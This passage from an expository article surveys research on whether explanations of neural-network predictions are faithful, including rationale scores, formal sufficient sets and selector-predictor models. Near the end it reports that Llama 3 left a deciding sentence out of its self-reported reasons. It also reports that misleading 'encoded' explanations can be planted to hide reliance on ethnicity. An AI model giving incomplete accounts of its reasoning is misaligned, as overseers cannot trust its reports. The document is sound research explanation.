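The original network's weights were the best on three tasks and practically tied for best on the fourth, while the adversary's did badly on three. So trained attention contains information about which words matter for the task. But the experiment didn't measure faithfulness, which concerns how much each word mattered to the recurrent network's own prediction.

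The adversaries are also weaker evidence against attention than they may seem. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, such counterexamples rely on the first assumption. If two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, each one's attention could be faithful to its own network. Jain and Wallace's shuffling avoids this problem because it changes the attention weights within a single network. It is good evidence that the distribution of attention hardly mattered for many predictions.

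Neither result necessarily extends to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training adversaries did not produce different attention for question answering or sentence inference. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation should be concerned about their adversaries. Jacovi and Goldberg saw the dispute as a reason to test every claim that a model is interpretable by design, including claims about the models that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends in place of opaque ones.

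### Whether people can judge faithfulness

Neither side in the attention dispute asked people whether the highlighted words looked right. Jacovi and Goldberg made it a rule that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They reasoned that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need it. Human raters can report only whether an explanation seems reasonable, which is plausibility.

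This argument applies only when nobody knows how the model works. Anyone can check an explanation of the loan networks against the table of their scores. For larger models, researchers can plant a clue. In one design that Lyu and colleagues describe, experimenters assign labels to film reviews at random, then change every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. A model that does better than chance must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to point to them. The experimenters know the right answer because they built the test, so checking explanations against it is consistent with the purpose of the rule. Still, a method that finds planted clues may fail on an ordinary model.

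Experimenters can also have people use an explanation to predict the model's outputs, then compare those predictions with the real outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior.

Human judgement is harder to avoid when deciding what an explanation means. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that a rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the chosen features, or that those features are enough to support it. If the bank highlights the missed payment of the applicant with both marks, the explanation of the "either" network is wrong on the first reading, because she would be refused even without the missed payment, but right on the second. Measuring the network can't show which reading she will adopt.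 In a 2021 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg themselves proposed judging explanations by the chain of causes that people read into them.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They argued that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. A critic can then reject any method by finding a counterexample, and several papers had rejected methods this way. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for ways to tell whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not for others. Recent work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter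 of degree.

However, an explanation can leave out information without being wrong. "Refused because there was at least one mark" omits the hidden units, but it is correct for everyone the "either" network refuses. Errors are unavoidable only when no explanation short enough to use is exactly right. That may well be usual for large networks, so faithfulness could still be a matter of degree, even though the loss of information alone doesn't establish this.

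Shanklin and colleagues show that scoring faithfulness by degree requires choosing what the explanation means, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They proved that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. "More faithful" is therefore ambiguous until someone makes these choices, some of which they think the explanation's purpose can justify. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

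An applicant also can't tell from an average score whether their own explanation is faithful. If a method gives 99 applicants in 100 a faithful explanation, the other one gets a false reason without knowing it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested grading faithfulness for small groups of inputs, or even single inputs, which would help, but they left developing such measures to future research.

### Same outputs or same steps

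Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs depends on how closely the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer match the model's actual activations.

The formula 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B) explains the behaviour of the original "either" network perfectly, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because it describes one hidden unit that detects clean records, whereas the network has two that count marks. The full trace matches every step of the network's computation but has the shortcomings already described, so an explanation can be explanatorily faithful without being good.

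Behavioural faithfulness may be enough for an applicant, because the formula correctly implies that someone with both marks must clear both to get the loan. An engineer may also need to know the network's internal steps. Suppose a fault fixes the first hidden unit at 0. The original network's score becomes −u2, which is never above 0, so everyone gets a loan. In a network built from the formula, the same fault makes the score 1 for everyone, so everyone is refused. An engineer who mistook the formula for a description of the original network's internal steps would therefore wrongly predict that the fault makes it refuse everyone.

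Even conclusions about behaviour depend on which inputs someone has checked. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give low scores to everyone in an ethnic group, most of whose members in the data have low incomes. A stand-in model that uses only income could match the credit model's outputs well and suggest that ethnicity played no part, but the two would disagree about a high earner from that group. An auditor could detect the bias without looking inside the credit model, by changing the ethnicity in an application while leaving the income the same. This check is still needed when the two models agree closely on typical applicants.

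## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness of a rationale

An auditor who changes one fact in an application and reruns the network is already doing most of what the two standard scores for a rationale require. The first score comes from keeping the rationale and removing everything else, and the second from removing the rationale and keeping everything else. Let s(x) be the model's score or probability for its predicted class on the input x. Then:

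sufficiency score = s(x) − s(rationale only)

comprehensiveness score = s(x) − s(x without the rationale)

The sufficiency score measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops when only the rationale is kept. A low score is good because it means the rationale is enough to support the prediction. The comprehensiveness score measures the drop when the rationale is removed, and a high score is good because it means the model needs the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a high score means the rationale is insufficient.

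Suppose the bank offers the missed payment, {A}, as the rationale for the applicant with both marks. If the reference input is a clean record, keeping only the rationale gives A = 1, B = 0, and removing it gives A = 0, B = 1.

| Network | Full input | Only A kept | A removed | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (good) | 0 (bad) |
| "Both" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (bad) | 1 (good) |

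The missed payment, {A}, is enough for a refusal but not necessary in the "either" network, and necessary but not enough in the "both" network. The high debt, {B}, gets the same scores as {A}. The whole file, {A, B}, gets perfect scores in both networks, because keeping everything changes nothing and removing everything leaves a clean record. The two scores are therefore informative only with a limit on the rationale's length.

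### From three conditions to a benchmark

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, set out three conditions for a good rationale in text classification. Sufficiency requires that the rationale predict the label as well as the full text does. Compactness limits the number of words and the number of separate stretches they form. Comprehensiveness requires that the words left over say much less about the label:

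H(Y | rest) ≥ H(Y | rationale) + h

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label Y remains, and h is a margin that the researcher chooses.

The third condition, comprehensiveness, was added because of a failure called degeneration. Some systems train one model, the selector, to pick the rationale and another, the predictor, to predict the class from it. Suppose the selector identifies the class itself, then always picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The predictor can then tell the class from the word's position. This rationale is sufficient and as compact as possible, but it explains nothing. It fails the comprehensiveness condition because all the words that indicate the class are still in the rest of the text.

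These conditions concern how much a piece of text reveals about the true label. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned two of these conditions into the drops defined above. The drops became candidates for measuring faithfulness because they concern one model's confidence in its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

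Many explanation methods score every word instead of choosing a rationale, so the result depends on how many top-ranked words one keeps. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, computed the drops at each length and averaged them. For each dataset, they used the same trained model to compare three ways of ranking words against a random order. The table gives the averages for film reviews, a fact-checking dataset (FEVER) and e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

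| Ranking | Reviews: compr. (high is good) | Reviews: suff. (low is good) | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

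LIME did best in every column. It had an advantage because it ranks words by what happens when some of them are missing, and the scores test rankings the same way. Attention did no better than a random order on FEVER's sufficiency score and worse than random on e-SNLI's. On the film reviews, attention's ranking was more plausible than LIME's, meaning it agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, with a maximum of 1), even though its faithfulness scores were worse.

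The models date from 2019, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They also show a weakness of averaging over rationale lengths. An e-SNLI input has about 16 words, so the top 1% or 5% is less than one word, and part of each e-SNLI sufficiency score reflects how the model performs on almost no text. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and they left open how to measure faithfulness.

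### When more than one rationale is correct

The "either" network's refusal of the applicant with both marks is overdetermined, meaning more than one condition was enough to produce it. A comprehensiveness score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the missed payment was irrelevant, since another condition may have produced the same refusal without it. If the bank reports {A} alone, it gives her a true sufficient reason, but she may pay off the arrears, apply again and be surprised by a second refusal.

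Shapley values are ½ for each mark in both networks, so they don't show this difference. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), makes the same point with an invented model that rates film reviews. The model gives 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7. The smallest set of words that preserves this output is "nice" alone. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have raised the score if "nice" had been absent.

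Camburu argues that both answers are correct. The sufficient set describes what the model used on this text, and the Shapley values average over what it would have done on reduced versions of the text. Papers had nevertheless compared the two kinds of method as if both should give the same answer.

A prediction may have more than one sufficient set of words. For example, a second invented model rates only the taste of a beer, and it gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. Either "Tastes" with "good" or "Tastes" with "refreshing" is sufficient. Many methods return only one such set. The SIS method returns several, but they can't overlap, so it would miss the second set here because both contain "Tastes".

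Sufficient sets can also leave out words that the model used. A third model adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and gives the maximum score of 1 to a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". The words "amazing" and "appearance" are enough for that score, but a rationale made of these two words doesn't show that the model also counted the good smell and the bad taste, which cancelled each other out.

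Scoring pairs of features as well as single ones is one remedy for the weakness of Shapley values. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that assign a number to each pair of words. For the loan networks, a simple pair score is the effect of both marks together minus the effects of each alone. The score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the "either" network, where the marks duplicate each other, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the "both" network, where they have an effect only together.

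### Whether human rationales pass

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested whether models depend on the words people mark to justify a label. It used six text datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, then a standard language model. These human rationales often scored badly. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. Their comprehensiveness scores for RoBERTa were between about 0.3 and 0.5.

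Two of their examples closely resemble the loan networks. In one, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator had marked only one. Keeping only the marked words did not lower the model's confidence, but removing them lowered it by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there. In the other example, the first sentence described a man who "sits" on a couch and the second a man "laying down" on it. An annotator had marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. The model's confidence fell by 0.998 when it was given only these words and by 0.999 when it was given everything else. The scores can't show whether the model needed the words in their context or just handled the two-word fragment badly.

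A model's default prediction can also distort the scores. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. The correct human rationale for a harmless comment is empty, and it looked almost perfectly sufficient and not at all comprehensive. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the "null difference", the drop in confidence between the full text and an empty one. After the correction, rationales for harmless comments turned out to be barely more informative than no text.

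They then deleted random words from the human rationales and measured how the two scores changed. In both loan networks the rationale {A, B} has perfect scores, but removing A from it reveals how the networks differ. In the "either" network, the remaining {B} is still sufficient but no longer comprehensive, since A alone brings a refusal. In the "both" network, {B} is still comprehensive but no longer sufficient. By this test, the evidence that people marked in film reviews and personal attacks was largely redundant, like A and B in the "either" network. In a reading-comprehension dataset, where each answer depends on several sentences, the marked sentences depended on one another.

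A drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions either. On that same reading-comprehension dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy rose when it was given only the human rationales, even though its confidence in its original predictions fell. The rationales left out some distracting text.

This suggests that human rationales might help in training. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether the sufficiency score predicts when they will. They trained four language models on versions of six datasets, with and without a penalty that pushed the model's attention towards the marked words. The penalty raised average performance in 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest improvement was in BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, whose F1 score for recognising arguments about topics not seen in training rose by 14%.

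The sufficiency score poorly predicted these gains and had no clear relation to how easily a model could learn to pick out the marked words. Three of the four models were correct more often on the tenth of texts with the largest drops than on the tenth with the smallest, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. This may be partly because the drop in their worked example is in the probability of the correct label, which can fall a long way only if it starts high. Kamp and colleagues suggest calling the score "contextual impact", because it reflects the effect of the rest of the text on the prediction as much as the rationale's contribution.

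### Guaranteed sufficient sets

The sufficiency score tests a rationale against only one replacement for the other inputs, so the choice of reference can make an inadequate rationale look perfect. In the "both" network, {A} fails when the reference is a clean record. If the reference is instead someone with high debt and no missed payment, keeping A = 1 gives an applicant with both marks, whom the network refuses. {A} then gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and its comprehensiveness score is still 1.

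A stricter definition considers every possible replacement. For a classifier f and an input x, a set of features S is a guaranteed sufficient set if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on S

The set of all features always satisfies this condition, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant, and *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls it an abductive explanation. For numerical features, "every input" needs bounds. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives each feature a lower and an upper limit and lets the features outside S take any value between them.

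For the applicant with both marks, the "either" network has two minimal sets, {A} and {B}, and the "both" network has one, {A, B}, so here the explanations do distinguish the networks. The definition also works for approvals. When the "both" network lends to someone with a missed payment and little debt, the minimal set is the low debt alone, because an applicant without high debt can't have both marks.

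A minimal set of features that guarantees a prediction isn't always the smallest such set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. The second and third together guarantee the prediction and neither does so alone, so they form a minimal set. But the first feature guarantees the prediction by itself, so the smallest set has only one feature.

### Sets whose change flips the output

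Counterfactual explanations start from changes that would flip the prediction rather than features that guarantee it. Ignatiev and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction while all other features stay fixed. For the applicant with both marks, the smallest counterfactuals therefore give the set {A, B} in the "either" network, and the sets {A} and {B} in the "both" network. The guaranteed sufficient sets are the reverse, with {A} and {B} in the "either" network and {A, B} in the "both" network.

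The swap is an instance of a general theorem. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal guaranteed sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and that the minimal flipping sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the guaranteed sufficient sets. They adapted a result on diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s.

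If a set S shares no features with some flipping set, then fixing S leaves every feature in that flipping set free to change, so the prediction can flip and S doesn't guarantee it. Conversely, if S doesn't guarantee the prediction, some change to features outside S flips it, and those features contain a flipping set that shares none with S.

The theorem can help find mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. Their case is a short text by a known author that starts a new thread and is encountered at work. They say that its only minimal guaranteed set is that the text is short and starts a new thread. But a short text is skipped only if it is both a follow-up and by an unknown author, so the flipping sets are {length}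 and {thread, author}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {length, thread} and {length, author}. They missed the second explanation, which is valid because the model always predicts "read" for a short text by a known author.

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), it also follows that a feature belongs to some minimal guaranteed set if and only if it belongs to some flipping set. In the reading example, the place where the person reads belongs to neither kind of set. A bank that publishes every minimal way to reverse a refusal therefore indirectly reveals every minimal set of reasons that was enough for the refusal. A single counterfactual reveals much less. If the "both" network's applicant hears only that clearing the missed payment would get her the loan, she doesn't learn that paying off the debt would also work.

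### The cost of a guarantee

The usual way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and try to drop them one by one. At each step, a program called a verifier checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. In the "either" network, A can be dropped first because B is enough, but B must then stay, which leaves {B}. Trying to drop B first would leave {A} instead, so the explanation the applicant receives depends on the order.

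Boumazouza and colleagues point out that it is unsound to save time by testing the features separately and dropping all those that pass. Two features can each be dispensable while the prediction depends on having at least one of them, as with the two marks in the "either" network.

Each check is hard, because verification is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest guaranteed set is harder still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. Roughly, one has to search through candidate sets, and checking each candidate is as hard as verification. Finding the smallest flipping set is easier, though still NP-hard, because a proposed flip can be checked by running the network once. This is one reason to use flipping sets to find the smallest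 guaranteed set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding the flipping sets and then computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than a direct search, although computing the hitting set is also NP-hard.

How large are these sets on real networks? Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, measured them for three kinds of image: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs. To save time, they merged units that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any set that is sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. Where the smaller network was too crude to settle whether a pixel could go, they restored some of the units and tried again. The guarantees covered changes within a fixed distance of the original image. Under a time limit, these were the average numbers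 of pixels in an explanation:

| Images | Time limit | One-by-one search on the full network | Search with merged units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

A digit image has 784 pixels, so the better method still kept about a quarter of the image. The guarantee is valid, but the explanation is hardly short. The time limit accounts for some of its size, since a search that stops early keeps pixels it might have dropped.

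*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) addresses the difficulty of scaling earlier exact methods, which had struggled beyond networks with tens of units. For one image given to a digit classifier with about 230,000 units, the standard method returned a set of pixels covering so much of the image that it was uninformative. One cause was that the method includes a pixel whenever the verifier runs out of time, even if the pixel doesn't matter. De Palma and colleagues instead sort pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved safe to change, those for which it has found a change that flips the prediction, and those it couldn't settle. For the same image, the second group was small and showed a recognisable change from one digit to another.

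Boumazouza and colleagues replace exact checks with cautious limits on the network's outputs, which take less computation. If the prediction holds even under the most pessimistic limit, they can remove a whole batch of pixels from the set at once. This method produced the first guaranteed sets of this kind for a ResNet, a widely used design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Because the limits are cautious, the sets may be larger than necessary. These networks are also still tiny compared with a large language model, which has billions of weights.

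Another approach is to choose a model that makes the problem easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies the search for smallest guaranteed sets in these models. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains that the number of checks this search needs grows only in proportion to the number of features, because no feature changes the effect of another. It also extends provable explanations to additive models whose features do interact.

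A weaker, probabilistic definition counts a set of features as sufficient if it preserves the prediction in, say, 95% of cases when the other features vary at random. Finding such a set exactly is still hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof that, for classifiers written as a certain kind of logical formula, the problem is NP^PP-hard, a level of difficulty that combines searching for a set with counting the inputs on which it works. Sampling gives quick estimates. In tests by Bassan and colleagues, Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about half a second per digit, compared with two minutes for their own method. But only 25% of its sets for digits and 3% of its sets for photographs were sufficient within the permitted distance. For SIS, the figures were 22% and 0%. Neither method is designed to guarantee sufficiency, so these results don't show that they fail at their own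 aim, but their output doesn't establish that the selected pixels determine the prediction.

### Inputs that could never occur

If a set of features must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, the guarantee must also cover unrealistic inputs, such as a digit image with random static in the background or a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of employment. A network can behave erratically on such inputs because nothing in its training resembled them. When it does, a minimal set must include extra features to rule out cases that will never arise, which makes the explanation larger for reasons unrelated to the input being explained.

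The guarantee survives the objection, because a set that fixes the prediction for all inputs also fixes it for the realistic ones. But the objection does undermine minimality, and so the claim that every feature in the set matters. For an auditor who worries about forged or corrupted files, the strange inputs may even be the important ones.

The common response is to let the free features move only a small distance from their actual values, as in the image experiments above. This makes verification easier, but the guarantee then covers only nearby inputs. These include images with faint static but exclude realistic alternatives such as the same digit in another person's handwriting. The guaranteed sufficient set can also be empty. If each mark in the "either" network may vary only from 0.75 to 1.25, the two marks always add up to at least 1.5, so the score stays at exactly 1 and no feature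 needs fixing. The applicant then learns only that the refusal is stable under small changes.

A better restriction would admit all the inputs that could really occur and no others. Nobody can write that condition down exactly for images, but it is more feasible for a loan file, where many of the rules are simple facts about dates and sums. With this restriction, however, the explanation depends on facts about the world as well as on the network. If every applicant with a missed payment also had high debt, a missed payment alone would guarantee a refusal by the "both" network, even though the network also requires high debt to refuse.

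## Models built to give a rationale before they predict

Finding guaranteed sufficient sets takes a lot of computation because it requires searching a trained network, and the sets tend to be large for images. Another approach is to build the classifier from the start as a selector and a predictor, the two-part design in which degeneration can occur.

### A selector and a predictor

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed this design for text. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. The system uses these probabilities to sample which words to keep and deletes the rest. A second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from the remaining words.

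Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data contains only texts and ratings, and the two networks learn together by reducing a single cost:

cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't, and the researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The loss rises with wrong predictions, long rationales and scattered ones. The last term penalizes scattered rationales by counting the switches between kept and deleted words. A text has too many possible selections to try them all, so the training procedure samples a few, computes their losses and makes those with lower losses more probable.

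Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. People had marked which sentences of about 1,000 reviews dealt with which aspect. The share of selected words that came from the right sentences measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It was 96% for appearance, against 81% for words chosen by attention weights, 95% against 88% for smell, and 80% against 65% for palate.

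The claim that these models' rationales are faithful rests on how the models are built. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), a team that included both sides of the 2019 dispute over attention weights, present a simpler version in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They train a classifier on full texts, rank the words by its attention weights or gradients, and then train a separate predictor on only the top-ranked words. They call the resulting rationales "faithful by construction" because the predictor had no other text to use. They mean faithful to this final predictor, and the ranking need not be faithful to the first classifier. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the same advantage a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction.

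### How an unselected fact can still decide the outcome

Suppose the bank replaces its "both" network with a system of this kind, whose selector may pass only one fact to the predictor. The selector passes on a fact in the applicant's favour if there is one, and otherwise passes on the missed payment. The predictor refuses the loan if the fact it receives counts against the applicant.

| A (missed payment) | B (high debt) | Fact passed on | Decision |
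|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | low debt (B = 0) | grant |
| 1 | 0 | low debt (B = 0) | grant |
| 0 | 1 | no missed payment (A = 0) | grant |
| 1 | 1 | missed payment (A = 1) | refuse |

This system makes the same decisions as the "both" network. The applicant with both marks receives the rationale "missed payment", and her debt never reached the predictor. But if she paid off the debt, the selector would pass her low debt to the predictor instead, and she would get the loan. Her debt affected the decision through the selector, so the certification that it was excluded is true only of the predictor, not of the whole system.

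Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two failures of this sort. In one, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selector infers the class and encodes it in the pattern of its selection, so the predictor can recover the class without using the words' meaning. The degenerate systems that pick the first word for one class and the last word for the other are an example. The selector could also encode the class in the number of words it selects, or select commas for one class and full stops for the other.

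The other failure, the dominant selector, is harder to notice because the rationale looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer is disappointed only that the film is so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts negative reviews better than "disappointed" does, because "disappointed" also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". A selector that has learned to imitate human rationales may classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but send the predictor "disappointed", since people avoid giving a country as their reason. The predictor can rely on "disappointed" because the selector sends it only after classifying a review as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction, yet a reader of the rationale would think the model had only misinterpreted "disappointed".

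Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether Trojan explanations can occur in practice by training a new classifier to predict a system's output from only the positions of the selected words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for the design of Lei and colleagues and for the version with separate training.

| System | Film reviews (chance 50%) | News topics (chance 25%) | Clinical trial reports (chance 33.3%) |
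|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 69.1% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | 54.2% | 35.4% | 38.9% |

In most of these cases, the positions of the selected words alone contain information about the output. This doesn't prove that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. If favourable reviewers tend to give their verdict at the end and unfavourable ones at the start, the positions will correlate with the output whenever the selector picks out the verdict, even if it hasn't learned to signal the output through position. A more direct test would keep the positions, replace the selected words with words of the opposite meaning, and see whether the predictor's output changes.

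A second test used only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. For film reviews, these features predicted the Lei system's output with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% when taken from the full text. Selection slightly strengthened the link between these features and the output, but the result has the same ambiguity.

### One selected feature can carry the class

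Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can reward such codes. They considered systems that are penalized for each feature they select, and tasks in which the input fully determines the class. If there are at least as many features as classes, the systems with the best training score select at most one feature per input.

The proof assigns each class its own feature. The selector works out the class from the full input and keeps only that class's feature. The predictor ignores the feature's value and infers the class from its position. Every prediction is correct, and a longer rationale would be penalized more without improving the predictions. Selecting more features allows more elaborate codes. In a digit image, there are 307,721 ways to select at most two pixels, enough for the selector to convey fine differences in uncertainty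 as well as the class.

The theorem describes the best possible score, which training may not reach. But Jethani and colleagues found that L2X, an existing method of this type, came close when allowed to select one pixel from each image of a digit. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model given whole images. They then gave the same single pixels to a checking model, EVAL-X, which had been trained on random subsets of pixels and so could not have learned the selector's code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays that showed either a normal or an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% with L2X to 54.0% under the same check.

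They also proved that joint training favours leaving out any feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die, using inputs that include troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan is informative when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. The selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, and the predictor can apply the right rule based on the kind of image it receives. The rationale shown to the doctor then omits troponin, even though troponin determined which image was selected.

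Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the input, as in EVAL-X, so that it can't adapt to the selector. On digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, and 86.7% under the check. In simulated data with a feature like troponin, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

### Defining and detecting encoded verdicts

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a general definition that covers all these cases. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E_v a variable that is 1 when the selector chooses exactly v. An explanation method encodes if, for some selections that really occur:

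P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

In words, knowing that the selector chose these features gives you information about the label y that their values don't. When the aim is to explain a model rather than the data, y is the model's output. Suppose the bank's four possible applicants are equally likely. Its two-part system then refuses half of the applicants with a missed payment, but it refuses all of those for whom the selector chooses the missed payment as the rationale. The selector's choice therefore carries information about the debt. The rationale "low debt" encodes nothing, because everyone with low debt gets the loan whether or not the selector chooses that fact.

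Puli and colleagues used the definition to evaluate the checks. They proved that EVAL-X gives its highest score only to explanations that don't encode. However, when a limit on length makes that score unattainable, EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports encoding explanations that score well on EVAL-X.

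REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues built images from a colour and two animal pictures. The colour determined which picture set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always chose the picture that set the label, never the colour. The bank's selector does the same thing with the debt.

The paper's own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the selection. With a large enough penalty, it ranks any explanation that doesn't encode above any that does. Trained models estimate that information, so its rankings can be wrong. An explanation can also score well without being very useful. In the animal experiment, always showing the bottom picture scored better than REAL-X's choices, even though that picture was often irrelevant to the label.

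They also applied the score to the language model Llama 3, which they asked to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. A second sentence in each review determined which of two adjectives described the film. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the right adjective but left out that sentence.

More recent work studies how such codes arise and how to prevent them. Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a link between words and labels even when the data contains none. In one beer review, the system selected a single full stop as its rationale for a positive rating. If a selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to associate them with positive ratings, which rewards the selector for picking them.

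To show how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns, they trained one on random fragments, each a tenth of a beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that much of its success may have been memorisation rather than a usable code. Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which selects words that push the predictor towards the wrong class. The predictor then learns to treat these selections as uninformative.

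The problem also occurs in self-explaining networks for graphs, which are data made of items and the links between them. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these networks can be as accurate as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most measures of faithfulness can miss this. Such explanations can arise naturally, but someone can also plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. A lender could therefore use a model with a reputation for transparency and still conceal that it relies on ethnicity.

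### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

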